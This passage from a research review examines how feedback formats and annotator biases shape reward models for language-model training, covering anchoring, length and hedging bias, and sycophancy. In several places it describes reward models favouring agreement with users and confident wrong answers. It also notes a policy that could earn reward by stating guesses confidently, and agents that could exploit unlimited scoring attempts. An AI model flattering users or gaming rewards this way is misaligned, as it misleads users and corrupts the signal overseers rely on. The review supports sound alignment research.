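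Without help, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested. When they could see the suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this increase. The share of highlighted suggestions that all five annotators accepted rose from 8% to 38%.

A majority vote can make the drift look larger than it is for each annotator. If each annotator has a 45% chance of marking a theme, a majority of five will mark it 41% of the time. If seeing the theme suggested raises each annotator's chance to 70%, a majority will mark it 84% of the time. Aggregating votes normally reduces random error, but it magnifies an influence that affects all the annotators in the same direction.

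Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they can't say whether the assisted labels were better or worse. With 20 themes to consider, GPT-4's suggestions may have reminded people of some they had overlooked. The assisted annotators felt more confident, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others. But the changes were large enough to alter a study's conclusions. "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motivation for vaccination in the unassisted labels, with 4 quotes, but it appeared in 19 when GPT-4 suggested themes as text.

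The suggestions didn't save time either. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Schroeder and colleagues propose showing annotators alternative ideas or the model's confidence instead of a single set of suggestions, but did not test this.

Anchoring also makes a system's mistakes harder to detect. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed themes and false ones. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, but they scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. A developer who tests a reward model on people's approvals of a chatbot's answers could get a similarly inflated score, since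 the test labels would contain the same mistakes that annotators accepted in training. To find those mistakes, the developer needs some annotators to answer the question themselves before they see the chatbot's answer.

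## Reward models trained on different feedback about the same outputs

The format of a question can change the labels people give, but a developer also needs to know whether it changes the reward model trained on those labels. Several research teams have collected two kinds of judgment on the same outputs, and some have trained a separate reward model on each kind. Most of the teams compared preferences with graded ratings, not with yes-or-no approvals. In some studies, software supplied the labels, which limits what we can learn from them about human bias.

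### Rating and comparing the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to judge 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. Bansal and colleagues combined three workers' judgments of each answer or pair, then converted the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4.

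| Result from ratings | Comparison: tie | Comparison: answer 1 wins | Comparison: answer 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 wins | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 wins | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, but the detailed results list that figure for GPT-3.5, a language model that did the same tasks.) In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and in only 14.2% they produced opposite winners. Ties were common in the ratings partly because about 80% of answers scored above 4, which left few levels to separate them.

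Ordinary disagreement between people may explain much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues also compared one worker's preferences with the majority of three others, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and preferences in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so two groups who answered different questions agreed about as often as people who answered the same one. The comparison is rough because a verdict from three people is steadier than a verdict from one, so two three-person verdicts on the same question should agree more than 62.7% of the time. The format may therefore still have some effect, but that effect is probably much smaller than 59.4% suggests.

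GPT-3.5 gave both ratings and preferences, so disagreement between people can't explain why the two differed for 58% of 42,000 pairs. They picked opposite winners in only 8.9%. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed, which helps explain why 47% of its comparisons were ties. When GPT-4 was the judge, ratings and preferences differed for 50% of pairs.

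Bansal and colleagues think that annotators pay attention to different qualities when they rate answers than when they compare them. The pairs with conflicting results were closer in quality, and the researchers suggest that people judge close pairs on one quality, such as accuracy or coherence. But the paper is inconsistent about which quality matters more in each format. According to the abstract, people give denser answers higher ratings but favour accuracy when they compare. In the paper's example, the people comparing chose the denser answer because the other was dull, while the people rating marked it down for its density. The study therefore doesn't clearly show which way either format skews the labels.

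People didn't seem to favor longer answers, which is a commonly suspected bias. The answers they preferred and the answers they rejected both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings didn't rise with length. However, all the answers were short, so a preference for longer ones would have been hard to detect.

### Testing a reward model with the question that trained it

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on preferences. GPT-3.5 supplied all the training labels because there were too few human labels. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. Human judges compared the selected answers with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, or rated both sets separately. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate compared with choosing an answer at random.

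| Reward model's training labels | Gain when judges compared answers | Gain when judges rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Preferences | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of testing favours the reward model trained on the same kind of feedback. The half of that conclusion about ratings is weak, because a win rate from 553 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points and the 0.7-point lead for ratings in the last column could easily be chance. Even the 5.9-point lead for preferences is only about twice its standard error. The data suggest that judges who compared outputs favoured the model trained on preferences, while judges who rated outputs found the two models about equal.

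The pattern seems more likely to come from the question annotators were asked than from the loss function. It appeared again when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences before training, so that both reward models learned from pairs. A developer who trains on approvals and also measures progress by counting approvals is likely to see good results regardless of the answers' true quality.

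### Ratings that trained a better translator

Ratings worked better than preferences in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, a machine translation study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler. They collected judgments on 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks. Sixteen people rated the translations from 1 to 5. Fourteen people saw two translations of the same sentence and chose one or said they had no preference.

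The two groups were about equally reliable. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, was 0.23 for the raters and 0.24 for the people comparing. Adjusting each rater's scores for that person's average and spread raised the raters' alpha to 0.28, which suggests that some raters were more generous than others. A developer can correct approvals for generosity in a similar way if each annotator judges enough answers. The people comparing agreed with their own earlier judgments more than the raters did, at 0.51 against 0.40, but in such a small group the difference could be due to chance.

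After Kreutzer and colleagues removed the least consistent people, agreement rose to 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for preferences. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) repeats these figures and points out that researchers had promoted training summarisers and language models on preferences without evaluating how reliable those preferences were.

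Kreutzer and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used that model to train a translation system. They repeated the experiment with simulated labels, which a program produced by comparing each translation with a reference. The middle column gives the correlation between the reward model's scores and a standard measure of how few edits a translation needs. The last column gives the trained system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations. The system scored 27.0 before this training.

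| Labels | Reward model's correlation with quality | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.22 | 28.1 |
| Human preferences | 0.13 | 27.8 |
| Simulated ratings | 0.26 | 28.2 |
| Simulated preferences | 0.13 | 27.8 |

Ratings beat preferences by a similar margin whether people or a program supplied the labels. Human bias can't explain the gap with the program's labels, so it may not be the reason for the gap with human labels either. Ratings may have given the reward model more information. Also, only about a fifth of the training batches came from the collected labels. The rest came from 90,000 other translations, scored automatically, which Kreutzer and colleagues added to keep the reward models from memorising the small set of judgments.

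### Both kinds of label from the same annotators

The studies so far don't separate differences between annotators from differences between feedback formats. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by collecting both ratings and preferences from the same annotators. Each annotator saw a prompt with two chatbot answers and rated both answers on helpfulness and four other qualities, using a five-point scale from 0 to 4. The annotator then chose the better answer, with no ties allowed, and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

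The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated closely (0.90) with the strength of the preference between them. But annotators saw both answers while rating them and chose between them right afterward, so some of the agreement may reflect a wish to be consistent. The experiment doesn't cover annotators who rate a single answer with no other to compare it with.

Annotators showed a possible bias toward the second answer, and it was almost the same size in both formats. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The second answer also had the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of pairs, against 33.9% for the first. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger chatbots may have written more of the second answers, or that annotators tended to favor the answer they read last. If the second explanation is right, switching from ratings to preferences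 did not remove the bias.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B on each kind of label. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score a good answer higher than a worse one.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
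| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The gap between reward models trained on ratings and those trained on preferences nearly disappeared once the loss gave more weight to strong preferences. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Their early experiments suggest that a developer who wants preferences should collect them directly, because models trained on preferences derived from ratings were noticeably worse.

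RewardBench measures how often a reward model agrees with whoever chose the correct answers. Wang and colleagues noticed this when their best model scored 85.7 on the benchmark's hardest chat tasks and a rival model, Skywork, scored 91.4. The two models were within 2.2 points on the subsets where people had chosen the correct answers. Skywork led by 11 to 19 points on those where GPT-4 had chosen them, probably because its training data included judgments by GPT-4. A reward model can evidently score higher on a benchmark by matching the labeller's tastes, so equal scores don't show that ratings and preferences contain equal amounts of bias.

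Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, also collected both kinds of label from the same people, this time for 150 Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each category of painting, rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 for brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They also made 45,900 comparisons between pairs of paintings on the same five criteria.

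The experts agreed more in their preferences than in their ratings. On Kendall's W, where 1 means that all the experts ranked the paintings identically, preferences scored 0.795 and ratings 0.697. Agreement was higher for preferences in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the advantage tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. Each expert made 612 comparisons for each quality but gave only 50 ratings. That difference alone would favour preferences, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgments.

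Experts who share a taste for a famous style will agree about it, so their agreement doesn't show that their judgments are accurate. The closest thing to an independent check was a set of high, medium and low tiers that the experts had settled by discussion. Rankings based on preferences put three paintings, one from each tier, in the right order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for rankings based on ratings. When the experts agreed on a painting's rating, Zhao and colleagues used it to fix the scale, so that a score of 4 meant roughly the same in every category. Preferences alone couldn't have fixed the scale, because the experts never compared paintings across categories.

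### What a forced choice picks up

In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs they had rated equally helpful. These preferences add useful information if they reflect real differences in quality. But when two answers are almost equally good, tone or formatting could also decide the choice.

There is evidence that the form of feedback can affect a judge's errors when the judge is a language model. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) compares model judges that choose between answers with those that give each answer an absolute score. A system could make the judges that chose between answers prefer a worse one by adding features they happened to favour. Absolute scores were less sensitive to these features and better reflected the quality of the answers.

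Part of the reason could be that scores are coarse. Suppose a judge values a correct answer at 3.3 out of 5 and a flawed one at 3.1, but the flawed answer's confident tone adds 0.3. In a comparison, the flawed answer wins by 3.4 to 3.3. If the judge has to give whole-number scores, both answers get a 3. Rounding removes the effect of the confident tone, but it also hides the real difference in quality. Approve-or-reject feedback is coarser still, so the tone would change a single judge's verdict only for answers close to the acceptance threshold.

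This protection weakens when many people judge each answer. Their perceptions vary, so a small bonus for tone pushes some of them over the approval threshold, and the average rises. In the earlier signal-detection example, flattery raised a strict annotator's approval rate for a bad answer from 31% to 62%.

Language models may also be more easily distracted than people when they compare answers. Wang and colleagues cite position biases of 25% to 75% for language-model judges, while their human annotators favoured the second answer by only about 5 points. The result still matters because developers often use language models to label training data. It shows that preferences are not always the safer choice, but it is not direct evidence about people or about yes-or-no approvals.

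### Experiments with simulated annotators

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) uses over 12,000 experiments to compare two ways of learning from the same preferences, the Bradley–Terry model and a method the paper calls classification. Classification splits each comparison into two labels, 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, and trains a model to predict each answer's label from that answer alone.

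The name is misleading for our purposes because nobody sorted the answers into stated categories. An answer gets a label of 1 for beating another answer, so it may be one that nobody would approve. The model learns an answer's chance of winning. If the rivals are random answers to the same prompt, this chance is the answer's average win rate, or Borda count, weighted by how often each rival appears. The score therefore depends on the source of the candidate answers in a way that true approvals need not.

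Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model as the annotator. It usually picked the answer it scored higher, but made random mistakes, more often when the scores were close. They varied its error rate from 5% to 38%. They then had each newly trained reward model choose the best of 500 answers, and scored the choice with the original reward model.

Classification generally did better than the Bradley–Terry model with anywhere from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In the full version of their paper, Sun and colleagues report the same general advantage on two more sets of prompts, again with a simulated annotator.

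They also tried asking the simulated annotator to compare answers to different prompts. This produced better reward models, especially when the two answers to a single prompt were usually similar. But the simulated annotator only had to look up two scores. A person asked whether a poem about autumn is better than an explanation of income tax might choose the poem just because they like poems, and the experiment couldn't detect that.

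Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback across ten tasks in which a program controls a simulated robot or car. Each task has a known reward, which they used to generate all the labels:

- ratings from 1 to 10 for short clips of behaviour
- comparisons between two clips
- demonstrations of expert behaviour
- corrections, which replace a clip with a better one
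- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such groups.

No kind of feedback was best for every task. Descriptions and comparisons of groups usually worked best, but demonstrations worked better for making a robot swim. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons in several tasks. When Metz and colleagues added random noise, reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons both matched the true reward less closely, while those trained on descriptions were more stable.

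The accuracy of a reward model poorly predicted the behaviour it produced. In one task, a simulated humanoid learned to move almost as well as an expert from reward models whose scores correlated only weakly with the true reward. In another, a four-legged robot performed badly even though its reward models' scores correlated strongly with the true reward. Errors in the labels may therefore harm the policy more or less than their effect on the reward model suggests.

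Neither study can show whether one feedback format biases people more than another, because a simulated annotator starts from the right answer and departs from it only as programmed. Adding random noise shows how each method copes with random noise. Researchers could add a preference for flattery, but they would have to decide how strong it is in each format, which is what a developer wants to find out. Metz and colleagues recommend studies with people for this reason.

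### Learning from desirable and undesirable answers

Approve-or-reject labels can also train a policy without a separate reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label for each answer. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

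The method begins by measuring how much more likely the policy has become to give an answer y to a prompt x:

r = log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the policy's probability of giving the answer and π₀ is the probability before this training. It compares r with a reference point z₀, the average of r over the policy's own answers. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the rest as follows:

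value of a desirable answer = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀))

value of an undesirable answer = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r))

loss = λ − value

Here σ is the logistic function and β controls how quickly the value levels off. The weights λ_D and λ_U let the developer count one kind of label more heavily, and λ in the loss is the weight for the answer's label. Suppose β and both weights are 1 and z₀ is 0. If the policy has become twice as likely to give an answer, r is 0.69. The loss is then 0.33 if the label is "desirable" and 0.67 if it is "undesirable", so training makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

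KTO's loss flattens out far from the reference point, which limits the effect of some mistaken labels. If an annotator marks an answer as desirable although the policy has already learned to avoid it, with r at −4, the slope of the loss is 0.018, compared with 0.25 at the reference point. The cross-entropy loss for approvals would have a slope of 0.98 for an equally unexpected label. KTO may therefore be robust to scattered mistakes that contradict everything else the policy has learned. It does not have the same protection against a taste for flattery that annotators share, because the mistaken labels reinforce one another and the policy learns from them from the start.

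Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which also trains a policy without a separate reward model but uses pairs of answers. KTO matched or beat DPO for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, both on tests such as math problems and in judgments by people and GPT-4. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples.

They had expected yes-or-no labels to give a weaker signal, which developers would offset by collecting more of them, so equal performance on the same data surprised them. An even simpler method, which gave preferred answers a reward of +1 and rejected answers −1, also matched DPO in every model they tried except the largest. Matching DPO meant little for models up to 7 billion parameters, because training on this feedback brought almost no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

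For the main comparison between KTO and DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues took existing preference pairs and labelled the winner desirable and the loser undesirable, so no annotator had approved or rejected individual answers. In the earlier example, the answer that dates both German events to 1989 would be labelled desirable because it beat one that said 1991 and 1992, although many annotators would have rejected both. The conversion also removes the acceptance threshold, since exactly half the answers are labelled desirable however lenient the annotators are.

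The results therefore show that a policy can learn a lot from one bit per answer. They can't show whether asking people for approval adds a bias, because both methods learned from the same human choices. If annotators had preferred flattery, DPO would have learned it from the preference pairs and KTO from the labels derived from those pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO's success doesn't depend on using data from preference pairs, but this claim also concerns how well the method learns, not whether approval feedback adds a bias.

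### Asking about specific faults

In classification feedback for training language models, the categories often describe faults. A developer writes a list of rules, such as "Don't claim to be human" or "Don't state a dose without a source", and annotators record which rules each answer breaks. A reward model trained on these labels predicts the probability of each violation. The developer can then subtract a penalty for each predicted violation from the score that a reward model trained on preferences gives the answer.

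Rubrics, which developers widely adopted in 2025 and 2026, extend this to what a good answer should contain. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no items with points attached, often written for a single prompt. For the question about Germany, it might give two points for dating the fall of the Wall to 1989, two for dating reunification to 1990, and one for being brief. A brief answer that gives 1989 for both would score 3 out of 5. In many systems a language model checks the items, which introduces the biases of model judges.

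Each rubric item is a yes-or-no judgment on a single answer, much like approval feedback, but the annotator needs less knowledge and decides a narrower question. To approve or reject an answer about when Germany reunified, an annotator has to know the date, while checking whether the answer gives 1990 only requires reading it. The expertise is therefore needed from the few people who write the items rather than the many who label answers. The annotator also has no opportunity to reward a charming tone.

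A rubric doesn't measure anything its author left out. An answer could meet all three items, add a false story about who opened the border, and still score 5. An evasive answer such as "in 1989 or 1990" might also pass the item about reunification. Every annotator who applies the rubric correctly will make the same mistake, so collecting more labels won't reveal it.

The error also depends on how the developer combines the items. Suppose annotators check ten rules and wrongly report a violation of each one 5% of the time. If a single violation means rejection, they will reject about 40% of faultless answers. If each violation instead deducts one point, a faultless answer loses half a point on average, but other answers lose nearly as much to false alarms, so the ranking hardly changes. The ranking would become less accurate if false alarms were more common for some answers than others, for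 instance because long answers contain more passages to misread.

Balagopalan and colleagues found that asking raters specific questions can also produce more violation labels than asking for a direct verdict. A reward model trained on rule labels could learn that strictness and penalise borderline answers that the developer would have allowed. The risk should be smallest where little is open to interpretation. Bansal and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no feedback may suit mathematical proofs, for example, because each step is either correct or incorrect.

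## Audits of trained reward models

To find out which features of an answer a reward model rewards, researchers change one feature, hold the answer's quality fixed and check whether the score moves. Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show this. For example, an auditor could add "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of the correct answer about Germany. The dates are still right, so a large drop in the score would mean that the model penalises hedging. The two scores can be compared, even though Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, because both versions answer the same prompt.

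A user may reasonably prefer a right answer without a hedge, so a lower score for the hedged version doesn't by itself prove that the reward model is wrong. A clearer test is whether the hedged right answer still scores above a confident wrong one. If it doesn't, confidence affects the score more than correctness does, and a policy could earn more reward by stating guesses confidently.

### Hedging, length and agreement

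*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on five reward models. Three came from the Skywork series, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The others were a model from AllenAI and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

With hedging, the share of right answers that scored above wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The reward models also penalised hedging when the answer was wrong, which is when a hedge is most useful. On a set of maths questions, the leading Skywork model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the confident version only 0.7% of the time.

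For each school maths problem, the length test compared a wrong solution with two right ones, a short one of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. The DeBERTa model scored the short right solution above the wrong one 50% of the time, no better than chance, but the padded one 84% of the time. The newer models had the opposite bias. AllenAI's model scored the short right solution above the wrong one 81% of the time, but the padded one only 56% of the time. Padding can make a solution worse, so a somewhat lower score would be reasonable, but a right solution should still score above a wrong one.

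Developers trained the newer models on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think the curation overcorrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a similar problem with two methods of reducing length bias, which lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggested an answer. They used only questions for which the reward model scored the right answer highest without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models switched to it on 24% to 63% of questions.

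Some of these switches may have nothing to do with agreeing with the user. The DeBERTa model abandoned the right answer 40% of the time even when the user suggested it, so almost any extra sentence seems to change its ranking. Its 63% rate of following wrong suggestions probably overstates its sycophancy. AllenAI's model followed wrong suggestions nearly as often, at 58%, but when the user supported the right answer, it abandoned that answer less than 1% of the time, so the user's opinion is the likely cause of its switches.

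### Why the correction failed for sycophancy

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from it. To find the direction in this list that corresponds to hedging, they averaged h over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1. Calling the result p, they replaced h with

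h − (p · h)p

This subtracts the part of h that lies along p, so the score no longer depends on it.

The method nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging and raised AllenAI's figure for padded correct solutions from 56% to 76%. Removing the directions for length, position and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The correction didn't work for sycophancy. The table gives the rates before and after the correction, averaged over four sets of questions. The middle column covers questions the reward model got right without help, and the last column covers those it got wrong.

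| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |

All five models lost more helpful agreement than harmful agreement. AllenAI's model became far less likely to accept a useful hint but barely less likely to accept a bad one. On the maths questions, it followed wrong suggestions 89% of the time, up from 76%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the direction for agreement overlaps with signals the reward model needs to judge quality. Hedging is easier to separate because it is a matter of wording, while the value of agreement depends on whether the user is right.

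Other corrections may do better. *BiasReducer* (2026) raised accuracy on three tests of reward-model bias by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, averaged over five models. But developers still have to know that a bias exists before they can correct it after training.

### What one dataset taught a reward model

An audit of a finished reward model doesn't show where its biases came from, so *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two OpenAssistant reward models. One was trained on three datasets, and the other on those three plus Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Differences between the two models suggest what the Anthropic data added.

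GPT-4 marked each text in the dataset for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was meant to teach, and the other 17 included eloquence and a positive tone. Revel and colleagues then fitted a regression to each model's scores:

score = baseline for the pair + [sum of β(k) × f(k) over all features k] + error

Here f(k) is 1 if the text has feature k and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β(k), called the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

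The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2.09 means that a harmless answer would beat an otherwise similar harmful one 89% of the time. An eloquent answer would beat a plain one 69% of the time, down from 80%. Training on the dataset therefore produced the intended preference for harmless answers and reduced, but did not eliminate, the earlier model's bias toward eloquence.

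When two features often occur together, a regression can attribute the effect of one to the other. For a more direct test, Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite about 1,600 pairs in a different tone. The later reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they checked, only positivity had a statistically significant effect. When the rejected answer became more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch from agreeing to disagreeing with the annotators rose by about 12%.

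The study's best-known finding is that the later reward model gave a higher score to the answer the annotator had rejected in 26% of all pairs. The earlier model did so in 43%. Both models disagreed with the annotator in 18% of pairs, and only the later model did in another 8%.

The 26% measures disagreement with the annotators, not error. If annotators picked the better answer in 74% of pairs, even a perfect reward model would disagree with them in 26%. GPT-4's judgments suggest that some of the labels were wrong. Among the pairs where GPT-4 found a difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, it agreed with the annotators 86% of the time when both reward models did too, but only 34% of the time when both reward models disagreed with them. This could be because the reward models were right where some labels were wrong, or because GPT-4 and the reward models share a bias. GPT-4 found no difference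 in 73% of pairs, so many of the labels may be close to random.

### Tracing sycophancy to preference labels

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for sycophancy in the labels themselves. They examined the Anthropic dataset, votes from the Chatbot Arena website, and Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. A language model judged whether the claims in each prompt were valid and how strongly each answer agreed with them. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

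The table's second column gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last two columns cover pairs in which only one answer agreed inappropriately.

| Dataset | Lean towards agreement | Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | Only the other answer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10.6 points | 8.8% | 6.4% |
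| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 points | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 points | 6.6% | 6.5% |

When only one answer agreed inappropriately, people preferred it 58% of the time in the Anthropic data, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The bias is weak in the first two datasets and practically absent in the third. The true bias could be a little stronger, because the language model matched human graders on only about 92% of test items, and random grading mistakes would pull the percentages toward 50%.

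The averages don't show the large differences between types of claim. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters leaned towards the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned against it by 2.3 points. Both groups gave preferences, so the form of feedback alone can't explain the difference between them.

One possible explanation is who wrote the prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) predicts that, if people reward agreement with their own views, the bias should be strongest when they judge answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to prompts they wrote, and Anthropic's annotators were told to choose as if they had written the requests. Users who press a thumbs-up button also judge answers to their own prompts, so the risk may be greater for them than for paid annotators, whichever question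 they answer. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so they don't establish that this explanation is correct.

Most of the preference for agreement was appropriate, because it appeared where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such labels could still cause harm if the reward model learns the simpler rule that agreement is good. This would be consistent with the failed correction for sycophancy, in which helpful and harmful agreement were hard to separate. But they didn't train a model on the labels, so the connection is a hypothesis.

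Sycophancy also has sources other than feedback. Across 14 chatbots, placing a description of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points, with no new training.

### Copying errors and correcting them

Random mistakes harm reward models less than systematic ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) illustrates this with a bias that raises the chance of preferring one answer from 50% to 53%. In a Bradley–Terry model, this gives the answer a score advantage of only 0.12, but the advantage recurs wherever annotators share the bias, and a policy trained on the scores can magnify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a condition under which a reward model learns such a bias. On pairs where only one answer agrees with the user, the reward model will favour agreement on average if the annotators' average bias towards the agreeing answer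 is larger than the model's average error.

A reward model can be more accurate than its labels if the mistakes in them don't follow a pattern it can learn. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, a model that learns only the real difference in quality will match 80% of the labels and be right every time. If the mistakes all favour flattering answers, a model that learns the annotators' rule will match every label but be right only 80% of the time. Agreement with held-out labels from the same annotators would therefore make the biased model look better.

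In *SEAL*, the annotators' mistakes were unknown. Other experiments use labels with a known flaw or labels from a weak model whose accuracy researchers can measure.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviours. The weights were fitted to the preferences of Gemma, a language model told to choose between answers by following the constitution that describes how Anthropic's Claude should behave. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive, so the reward model had learned Gemma's preferences rather than its instructions. In this design, a developer can prevent that particular error by forbidding positive weights for undesirable behaviours, but only for behaviours that have been named.

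Candidate answers can also skew the labels. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), better answers tended to contain an irrelevant feature, and the resulting reward model scored answers with that feature higher in 77% of new cases.

Correction is more common in weak-to-strong experiments, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. The larger model may have learned more about good answers than its teacher, so it can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on correct preference labels, used them to label new pairs, and trained larger reward models on those labels. After training on Anthropic's harmlessness data, one larger model was 1.5 points more accurate than its teacher on similar pairs, but only 0.5 points more accurate on another harmlessness dataset. The gain seems to have come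 partly from learning patterns specific to the first dataset.

Le and colleagues got better transfer by penalising large shifts in the larger model's internal representations from where they were before training. The penalty is meant to preserve information the model already held about good answers. Their method did best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one of the larger models was still 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on a new dataset.

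Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured correction as a share of the largest possible gain:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

After a week of tuning existing methods on chat preferences, two researchers closed at best 0.23 of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and that of a student trained on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student with correct labels 80%, closing that share of the gap would put the teacher's student at about 65%. A team of AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, but they could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, which made the test easier to exploit.

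One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels by estimating how often the teacher errs on different kinds of pair, then using Bayes' rule to combine each label with the larger model's own opinion. If the teacher is unreliable on a pair, the larger model's opinion counts for more. When Wen and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4 on production data about helpfulness, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. They found the model's own preferences between the answers too weak to correct the labels, but suspect that a better way of asking for them might have helped.

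Labeling errors are easier to correct when the labels come from several sources that make different mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a strong model learned how much weight to give each of several weak models, and it usually gave the most to the best one, even though that model was not identified in advance. Weighting the sources this way would not correct a preference for flattery that all the annotators share.

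A weak model's mistakes may also be easier to correct than people's. A small model often mislabels an answer because it lacks knowledge that a larger model has. But when human annotators favor flattering answers, a language model trained on human writing may have learned the same preference, which would reinforce their error.

### The missing comparison with approvals

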